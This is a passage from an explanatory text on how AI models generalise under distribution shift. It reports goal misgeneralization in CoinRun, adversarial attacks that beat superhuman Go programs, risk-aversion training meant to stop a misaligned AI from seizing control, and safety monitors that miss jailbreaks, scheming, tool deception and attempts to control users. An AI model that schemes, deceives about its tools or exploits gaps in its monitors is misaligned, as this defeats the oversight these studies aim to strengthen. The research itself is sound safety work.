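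4. Measure the error in each withheld condition separately, and report the highest as well as the average.
5. Add two controls. A model trained on all the values shows what error is achievable, and a predictor that ignores the relevant feature shows how much of the score is luck.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. By default the coin is at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these default levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

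Training on many levels does not prevent this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. The trained agent was only 3.63% above the baseline, and that margin plausibly came from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000), the agents went for the coin far more often. Randomising its position in more levels helped further.

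Such a small number of exceptions can be enough here because "get the coin" earns the reward in every level. Without exceptions the two goals earn the same reward, so each exception favours the coin. In the coloured digits example, by contrast, shape agreed with the label only 75% of the time, so the test environment had to supply more than 13.3% of the examples before ERM favoured shape.

The agent can also generalise to positions it never saw. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. But a few exceptions to the usual position are not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese placed in a region around the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, although the corner itself was by then an unreliable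 guide. The cheese and the location were again both available as goals, so the number of exceptions needed seems to depend on which goal is easier to learn.

### How the test can mislead

A withheld condition can leak into training in other ways. Photographs from a withheld camera may be on web pages used for pretraining, or the developer may choose settings by their effect on the withheld cases, as happened with the coloured digits. Developers rarely know everything that a large pretrained model has seen, so the cleanest experiments of this kind use small models trained from scratch.

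A test may also withhold too few conditions. Ten thousand photographs from one withheld camera give a precise measure of the model's error, but only for that camera. By the same calculation as for random training environments, a model that passes in all ten conditions drawn at random could still fail in up to 26% of all such conditions, at 95% confidence. If it passes in a hundred, the limit falls to 3%.

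A third fault, which is harder to notice, is that the withheld case may be easier than it looks. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) give an example in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They listed about 7 million formulas with one variable and at most six operators. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs from a formula and had to write a formula that gave the same outputs. Voigt and colleagues compared formulas by structure (how the operators fit together) and by behaviour (the shape of the graph). For each comparison, they trained models on formulas from the central 80% of the range and tested them on new formulas from the centre and from the outer 20%.

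Withholding unusual behaviours did not reduce the models' first-attempt success rate, which was 13.1% both in the centre and outside it. Withholding unusual structures reduced the rate from 18.8% to 13.0%. The model has to write a formula, and a formula with a familiar structure can produce an unfamiliar graph. A developer who had withheld only behaviours might have concluded that these models extrapolate with no loss of accuracy.

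Part of the drop for structures could occur because the outlying formulas are harder for any model. A control model trained on the full range of structures would show how much of the drop comes from withholding them.

### Formulas near the training data

Voigt and colleagues also varied model size from two to eight layers. Success rates rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. The gap between familiar and withheld structures widened as the models grew. Among test formulas from outside the training distribution, those the models solved were closer on average to the nearest training formula than those they failed on.

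In a separate experiment, Voigt and colleagues kept the training set at 1 million formulas but changed how they selected them. The table gives the success rate on the first attempt.

| Training set selected for variety in | Tested on variety in both | Tested on variety in behaviour | Tested on variety in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
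| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The training set selected for behaviour gave the highest and lowest scores in the table. Selecting for both criteria gave the best worst-case score with the same amount of data.

The experiments are weak evidence for Voigt and colleagues' view that the slow gains from compute are a fundamental bottleneck of transformers, because the networks had at most eight layers and wrote each formula without intermediate reasoning. Current coding models reason at length and can run their programs before answering, so the success rates here are a poor guide to theirs. The networks' limitations matter less for the comparison between selection methods, because all the networks compared shared them.

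### A threshold in the variety of tasks

A model can fail to generalise when the diversity of its training tasks is below a threshold. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* with transformers that learn a linear relation from examples in their input. Each task is a set of ten weights w, corresponding to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The transformer receives up to 50 inputs x with their outcomes y = w·x, and must predict the outcome for the last input.

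The training tasks came only from a cap on the sphere, containing all points within an angle φ of a fixed direction. At φ = 180° the cap is the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained one model for each of twelve angles and tested each one in narrow bands up to the opposite pole.

Below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly outside it. Above 120°, the error was low and about the same in every band. The threshold moved to about 135° with noisy outcomes, but it stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues used two, three or ten layers, so a deeper network did not make up for missing variety.

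In a grid of 480 models trained on 4 to 2,048 different tasks, neither a wide angle nor a large number of tasks helped without the other.

In ten dimensions, a cap at the 120° threshold contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of the surface is near the equator. In three dimensions, where the threshold was similar, the cap contains 75%. The models generalised to the remaining tasks without seeing any of them, but only after training on data from most of the space.

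The transformers' ability to generalise at all is also surprising, because the best possible predictor for the training distribution assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap and so fails on them whatever examples it is given. The transformers succeeded because they did not learn that predictor. Above the threshold, they behaved much like ordinary least squares, which treats all weights alike. Below it, the specialised models beat least squares on training tasks when given only a few examples, but their specialisation hurt them on tasks outside the training distribution.

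All the withheld tasks were still linear, and even a narrow cap includes some variation in all ten directions. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed on shifts such as new distributions of x, new kinds of relation between x and y, and weights at right angles to all those in training. The last case resembles the drug example, where the training hospitals never varied the dose independently.

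### More kinds of tool or more data

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of diversity and quantity of training data on language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on two series of datasets. Each dataset in the first series had 12,000 examples, but the number of specialist fields the tools came from rose from one to four. The second series grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples of web research, which used only search and browsing tools.

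On nine benchmarks with new tasks and sets of tools, models trained on diverse tools did consistently better than models trained only on web research, with a quarter of the data. Adding more web-research examples mainly improved performance on web research, and on most of the other benchmarks the models trained on the largest web-research dataset fell further behind. With 48,000 examples in each dataset, training on 373 tools gave an average score of 32.2, compared with 22.5 for training on the two web tools.

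Adding new kinds of tool raised scores more than combining familiar tools in new ways. When Chen and colleagues used only finance tools and combined them in more ways, scores improved a little and soon levelled off. Scores rose faster and for longer when they added tools from other fields, although the number of distinct combinations grew at a similar rate.

Narrow training can even make a model worse at other tasks. WebExplorer-8B, which other researchers had trained for web research from the same base model, scored 17.8% on a benchmark of tasks with medical records, compared with 38.4% for the base model.

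This experiment is a less strict test than the previous two because the diverse training data and several of the benchmarks both covered finance and medicine. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiar subject matter. Chen and colleagues' best model gained 32 points over the base model on a finance benchmark, but only about 7 each on software engineering and a collection of 604 tools. The tool collection is hard for every model tested, which may explain part of the difference. Withholding all finance data from training and then testing on finance would be a stricter test.

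### Accidental correlations at three model sizes

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by *post-training* it on a mixture of datasets, each meant to teach a certain behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3, a family of models with public training data, to examine what else such datasets teach.

One of Tülu 3's datasets pairs about 250 false-premise questions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that reject the premise. The training mixture had too few questions of the same form with a true premise, so Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Formal vocabulary had a similar side effect, in that the model tended to answer elaborately worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding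 dataset.

Murray and colleagues measure such a correlation by intervening on one feature of the input. They add the suspected trigger to a set of prompts, leave the substance unchanged and compare the answers. They once restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like data-extraction tasks from the training set. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2, which had different training data, hardly changed.

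The Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning data, so they can be used to compare model sizes. Murray and colleagues measured three correlations in each model, including one between questions in Malay or Indonesian and short answers. All three models had clearly learned the correlations. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no regular decline with size. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some correlations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

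Changing the data worked better. When Murray and colleagues added questions about real inventions with correct answers, or removed some of the false ones, the models rejected fewer true facts while still rejecting more than 90% of the false ones. So once a developer knows about a correlation, correcting for it may be quite easy.

### From a hundred dollars to astronomical stakes

Some interventions are too dangerous to include in training. One proposal for limiting harm from a misaligned AI is to make it risk-averse about money and other resources, so that it would rather accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing control. Developers can train this preference only on small gambles, but it has to hold for enormous ones.

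Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this shift. Training uses prizes of up to $100, and the final test uses stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The target is an agent whose utility for x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Such an agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in 2% of the tests with astronomical stakes. After fine-tuning on examples of the desired choices, it did so in about 70%. Two other methods reached 52% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference generalises, but not yet consistently enough to serve as a failsafe.

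The higher stakes may also make the questions easier, because with such large losses the formula reduces to choosing the gamble with the smaller chance of a loss. A typical medium-stakes item offers a choice between two gambles, one with a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the other with a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. A model that had learned only to avoid losses would choose correctly without having learned the target preference. The benchmark therefore also includes gambles that the target agent should accept, to detect excessive caution.

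In a follow-up study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) withheld the question format instead. They trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character and on open-ended situations, but not on menus of options with numerical probabilities, and compared them with models trained directly on the benchmark's questions. The tests then changed the format, for example by embedding the choice in a longer piece of work, requiring a tool call, or replacing numbers with words such as "likely".

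Two Qwen models trained on the benchmark's format chose correctly on 46% to 57% of the reworked questions, compared with 90% and 95% for the best character-trained versions. When the questions no longer listed options, the benchmark-trained models often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble. On two Gemma models, however, benchmark training did as well as character training or better.

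The Qwen result somewhat overstates how well character training works, because 90% and 95% are the best results from twelve versions with different descriptions. The largest Gemma model also failed in the opposite direction after character training, as it was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion. A developer who tested only larger stakes, or only one family of models, would have missed most of these results.

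### Letting an opponent search

In all these experiments, researchers had to think of the condition to withhold. The strictest version of the test uses an opponent that searches for inputs that make the model fail, because the search isn't limited to conditions the researchers thought of. The failure rate the opponent achieves is a lower bound on the worst-case error. If an opponent can win 56% of its games against a program, the program's worst-case loss rate is at least 56%.

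Murray and colleagues found many of their correlations in this way. Their search combines features of prompts, scores the answers for a particular kind of failure, and gives more weight to the features that led to high scores. For example, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered "no" to "Is 2+5 equal to 7?" in all 20 trials but never answered "no" to "Can 2+5=7?". An ordinary arithmetic test could easily contain only one of these wordings.

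The best-studied case comes from the board game Go, where programs have long been far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary, a second program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its main strategy, the *cyclic attack*, is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround and capture the ring before KataGo responds to the threat. A human expert learned the attack and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. The adversary is weak enough that amateurs can beat it.

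KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also built their own defence, in which the network and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how often adversaries beat each network. A network plays better when it examines more positions per move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

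| Network | Strategy of the adversary | Positions per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, new variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Not cyclic: luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
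| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |

The defences had some effect, since attacks succeed less often against well-defended networks that search deeply. But new attacks still took little computing power. The last adversary in the table needed less than 5% as much as the network it beat. Most of the cyclic attacks look to a human player like slight variations on the same idea.

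The weakness appears in several programs and more than one architecture. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs that lose to cyclic attacks. All of them used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer. An adversary beat it in 78% of games, according to Scientific American. The researchers suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

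The comparison with CoinRun helps explain why the extra training games were not enough. Randomizing the coin's position in even 2% of levels covered the full range of positions. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the games were against an adversary, but each adversary used only its own version of the attack. The network learned to handle those versions without learning the general pattern.

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and whether later ones would withstand a new search is unknown. KataGo now supports transformers too, but the 78% result gives little reason to expect that a change of architecture alone would help.

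Passing a test is evidence only about the interventions tried. The network from the ninth round lost just a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against, but that record did not predict its results against the next adversary. An unsuccessful search shows slightly more, that an opponent with a certain starting point and budget failed to find a weakness. Three of the networks from earlier rounds seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games, but the final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three.

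## Using adaptation, new experiments or abstention where no guarantee holds

When neither the training data nor the tests put an acceptable limit on the worst-case error, a developer can let the model adapt to a shift, run an experiment to measure the missing effect, or have the model abstain where it has no basis for a prediction.

### What an adaptable agent has to know

A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 introduction for mathematicians, contrasts the thermostat with an agent that keeps succeeding after someone changes those mechanisms. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, worked out what such an agent must know.

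The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. In classification, for example, the decision is the predicted label. Before deciding, the agent receives an exact description of the shift. Its *regret* is the expected utility of the best policy for the shifted environment minus that of its own policy.

The theorem requires a regret of at most δ under a wide set of shifts. These include every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. They also include shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs, and random mixtures of local interventions. The interventions can affect any environment variable, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt assume that each variable has finitely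 many values, that the decision doesn't affect the utility through the environment, and that no single policy is best under every distribution.

Except in some finely balanced cases, the policies of such an agent then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ = 0 and grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to calculate a low-regret policy for any known shift of this kind.

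### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof relies on finding points at which the agent's decision changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, A and B. The agent receives a utility of 1 if its decision equals A and 0 otherwise. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but the researcher doesn't know this number.

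The agent chooses 0 if it learns that B is fixed at 0, and 1 if it learns that A is fixed at 1. The researcher describes a mixture in which B is fixed at 0 with probability q, and A is fixed at 1 otherwise. Choosing 0 has an expected utility of 0.7q, and choosing 1 has 0.3q + (1 − q). The two are equal at q = 5/7, so the agent switches there. The researcher can calculate the unknown probability from the switch point alone, as 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

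The same procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0. Since the two probabilities differ, B must influence A. The general proof applies this step to the causes of the utility, then to their causes, and so on.

### What follows for training data

If the training data fits several causal models that call for different policies, it cannot guarantee low regret in all of them. Suppose a signal and a pump are each on half of the time and agree 90% of the time. The signal might control the pump or only report its state, and the training data would be the same either way. If an agent that has to tell from the signal whether the pump is on learns that an engineer has reversed the signal, its best answer depends on which model is true.

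If the signal controls the pump, the pump follows the reversed signal, and "on" still means "on" 90% of the time. If the signal only reports the pump's state, "on" now means "off" 90% of the time. Any rule that does well in one case does equally badly in the other, so the best guarantee comes from guessing at random, which is right half the time in both. No agent can therefore guarantee a regret below 40 percentage points, even though it knows exactly what the engineer did.

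The agent may still get the right answer by chance, and it may need less than a full causal model if it faces fewer shifts. In the drug example, an agent that is only used in hospitals with older or younger patients never needs the drug's true effect. Unlabelled data can also help. Richens and Everitt point out that if a shift in the outcome changes the distribution of the inputs, the outcome must influence them.

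Success at many new tasks is weaker evidence than success under many shifts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals in one environment must contain an accurate model of how its actions change that environment. Cifuentes (2026) extended this to agents that randomise and to partly hidden environments in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Such a model need not include the direction of influence between two simultaneous variables, and the pump example depended on that direction. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models with low average error from agents that failed completely on some goals, so an agent can have a good model of its environment and still have a very bad worst case.

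### Agents that change their surroundings

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover most robots and other agents whose actions affect the world. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan prove a similar result for such agents. In one of their examples, an AI system controls a sprinkler and is rewarded for wet grass but penalised for using water, so its decision affects its reward partly through the state of the grass.

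The method in their workshop paper requires more assumptions. The researcher must already know the variables directly connected to the decision, the links between them and the probabilities of the decision's immediate effects. The agent must also be optimal under every mixture of local interventions. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the more distant parts of the causal model.

### Objections to the assumptions

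Real agents seldom receive a description of what has changed. A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, compares such a description to a sense organ outside the world. Richens and Everitt answer that unknown shifts are harder, because an agent that can handle shifts without a description could also handle them with one, by ignoring it. Such an agent therefore needs the causal model too.

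This answer doesn't make the converse hold, because a causal model is of limited use to an agent that can't tell which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts to land on heads 75% of the time. The shift might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails. If the coin now shows tails, it would have shown tails without the first shift, but heads without the second. The agent can't tell which shift occurred by watching the coin alone.

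Their planner assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift and updates it after every observation. They prove that standard planning algorithms still apply. However, the planner needs a correct causal model and a list of possible shifts, and it maximises expected reward given its starting probabilities, not worst-case reward.

The forum post also objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. A researcher can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not use one internally. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "world model", but it doesn't affect the argument about training data, which depends only on the information the agent has.

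Requiring low regret under every intervention is also strict. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only low average regret over a suitable set of goals, and still recovers the approximate effects of an agent's actions, provided that choosing an action is an intervention.

Most deployed models adapt by further training. This requires no description of the shift, but it does require data from after the shift, so it cannot help the first patients affected. Causal knowledge can speed up adaptation, because a shift that changes one mechanism leaves the others usable. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that in models of one cause and one effect, the causal version adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause.

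### Choosing the experiment

An experiment can measure the missing effect before the shift occurs. In the pump example, one experiment is enough, in which an engineer sets the signal by hand and checks whether the pump responds. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) similarly uses interventions on single variables to separate causal graphs that cannot be distinguished by observation.

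When several effects are unknown, the developer has to decide which to measure first. Suppose the new hospital can change the dose of the original drug by up to 10 units, with an effect between −2 and 2 per unit, and the dose of a second drug by up to 20 units, with an effect between −0.5 and 0.5 per unit. A predictor that ignores both doses can be wrong by 20 + 10 = 30, or 900 in squared error, apart from noise. A trial of the original drug reduces this worst-case squared error to 100, while a trial of the second drug reduces it only to 400. The developer should therefore test the original drug first, even though the second drug's dose can change by twice as much.

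A general rule is to assume that each feasible experiment gives its least favourable result, calculate the lowest worst-case error any predictor could then achieve, and choose the experiment for which this error is smallest. The best experiment may combine several changes. For example, if the hospital always raises the second dose by two units for each unit of the first, a single trial that raises both doses in that ratio measures their combined effect. The trial doesn't show the separate effect of each dose, but the predictor doesn't need those for this shift.

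The size of the change in the trial matters as well. If a trial raises the original dose by u for n patients, the estimate of its effect has a standard error of 1/(u√n), once the analyst subtracts the known contributions of age and the usual dose. A later shift of size s multiplies that error, which adds about

s²/(n u²)

to the expected squared error. With 100 patients, a trial change of 1 and a later shift of 10, this is 1. With a trial change of only 0.1, it is 100, and the trial would need 10,000 patients to bring it back to 1. A trial close in size to the expected shift also relies less on the assumption that the effect is linear.

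### When acting counts as an experiment

An agent intervenes whenever it acts, so ordinary use can supply some of the missing data. But its records are equivalent to experimental data only if no hidden cause of the outcome influences its choices. If a dosing system reads nurses' notes about severity and the training records omit those notes, severity again confounds the estimated effect of the dose. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents built from several modules and proves that accuracy on observed data alone cannot remove the resulting error.

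Deliberate random variation solves this problem. If the system adds or subtracts 0.5 from each dose at random and records which it did, 10,000 patients are enough to reduce the extra error at s = 10 to 0.04. Doctors would have to judge whether variations of that size are acceptable.

Some interventions are too dangerous, slow or expensive to try, and there may be too many to try them all. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that interventions helped its models handle more agents than in training. It also concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions is practically intractable.

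### Ignoring an input and declining to answer

If nobody can measure the effect, the model can avoid relying on it, as Kostin and colleagues' optimal predictor does when large shifts in unseen directions are possible. The unknown effect could be positive or negative, so any weight that helps in one case hurts by the same amount in the other, and a large shift multiplies the harm. The weight does improve predictions in familiar conditions, but by at most 0.64 in the drug example.

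Zero is the best coefficient only because the limits on the effect were symmetrical. If medical knowledge showed that the drug never raises the symptom score, so that its effect lies between −2 and 0, the best coefficient for s = 10 would be −1, and the worst-case error would fall from 401.64 to 104.24. Background knowledge that only rules out one sign can thus greatly reduce the worst-case error.

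A predictor that ignores the dose still answers every case, sometimes with large errors. A system can instead decline to answer and refer the case to a person. Suppose we treat a referral as equivalent to a squared error of 20. Ignoring the dose has a worst-case error of 1.64 + 4s², so referral is better once s exceeds about 2.1. To apply this rule, the system has to detect that the doses have shifted.

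### The limits of detection

Larger shifts are easier to detect. Doses in the training hospitals have a standard deviation of 1, and a detector that flags doses above 2.33 raises a false alarm for 1% of ordinary patients. It flags nearly all patients after a shift of 10 and 75% after a shift of 3, but only 9% after a shift of 1. No other detector that uses one dose at a time can do better at the same false-alarm rate. Averaging the doses of 25 patients raises the chance of detecting a shift of 1 to more than 99%, but by then the model has made 25 predictions.

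No detector can catch every shift. If it accepts 99% of familiar inputs, a new distribution can lie entirely among the inputs it accepts and raise no alarm. Collecting more familiar data makes the detector's boundary more precise but doesn't remove this possibility. Guaranteeing detection therefore requires a separate assumption about which shifts can occur.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also doesn't show whether the model is wrong about them. In the drug example, after the doses rise by 10, the inputs are the same whether regression is still accurate or has an error of 785, so a detector that uses only inputs can't distinguish the two cases. It will also miss changes that affect only the labels.

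### A small safety classifier against a large one

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers to flag harmful conversations with AI assistants, leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They then measured how many of the withheld failures each classifier caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations.

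Some classifiers also had one or both of two detectors. One measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from their usual values on safe conversations. The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier, with and without both detectors, to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier.

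| Withheld failure | Small classifier | Small, with both detectors | Large classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 12.4% | 35.9% | 32.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed tool use | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheming | 35.8% | 43.3% | 24.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 40.6% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
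| Attempts to control the user | 60.8% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of the seven | 21.5% | 29.9% | 28.5% |

Feng and colleagues' averages, which also include familiar failures, are 36.7% for the small classifier with detectors and 36.0% for the large one. By either calculation, the detectors helped about as much as a twentyfold increase in size. The small classifier's narrow lead depends on scheming, where it beat the large one even without detectors. In the Gemma 2 family, a 2-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors averaged 34.8% by Feng and colleagues' calculation, compared with 40.4% for a 27-billion-parameter classifier alone.

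Combining the two approaches worked better in the Qwen family, where the large classifier with both detectors averaged 37.0% on the seven withheld failures. But even this combination caught less than 1% of each kind of tool deception and of the insecure code.

Detectors also flag unfamiliar conversations that are harmless. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma classifier flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili when it used the activation detector, and none when it didn't. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged. Developers can therefore fix such false alarms with a few added examples once they know about them.

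### Whether more varied failures help

Feng and colleagues also tested whether training a classifier on more kinds of failure helps it recognise new ones. For each withheld kind, they trained one classifier on the other six together and compared it with six classifiers trained on one kind each. They counted a conversation as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. If the single classifier does better than the six, it has learned something from the variety of failures beyond the withheld kind's resemblance to any one of them. The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

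| Withheld failure | Original training data | Any of six separate classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Undisclosed tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
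| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly improved detection of scheming and undisclosed tool use, but not of jailbreaks, sycophancy or attempts to control the user. Insecure code remained almost undetected. Only the gain for scheming appeared in all six models tested. The comparison is somewhat biased against variety, because six classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Even so, the results give developers no reason to assume that a broader collection of known failures will cover new ones.

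### Matching the option to the gap

A developer can go through the options in this order:

1. If someone will know what has changed, and the causal model covers its effects, recalculate the predictions for the new conditions.
2. If an effect is unknown but safe to measure, run an experiment. Start with the one that most reduces the remaining worst-case error, and make the change about as large as the expected shift.
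3. If no experiment is possible beforehand, but early mistakes are cheap and outcomes arrive quickly, retrain the model in use and randomise some of its actions.
4. If mistakes are expensive but the shift would be visible in the inputs, refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Test the detector on kinds of shift withheld from its training.
5. If a harmful shift could leave the inputs looking normal, use the model only where someone can prevent that shift. Where nobody can, and a single mistake would be unacceptable, do not use it.
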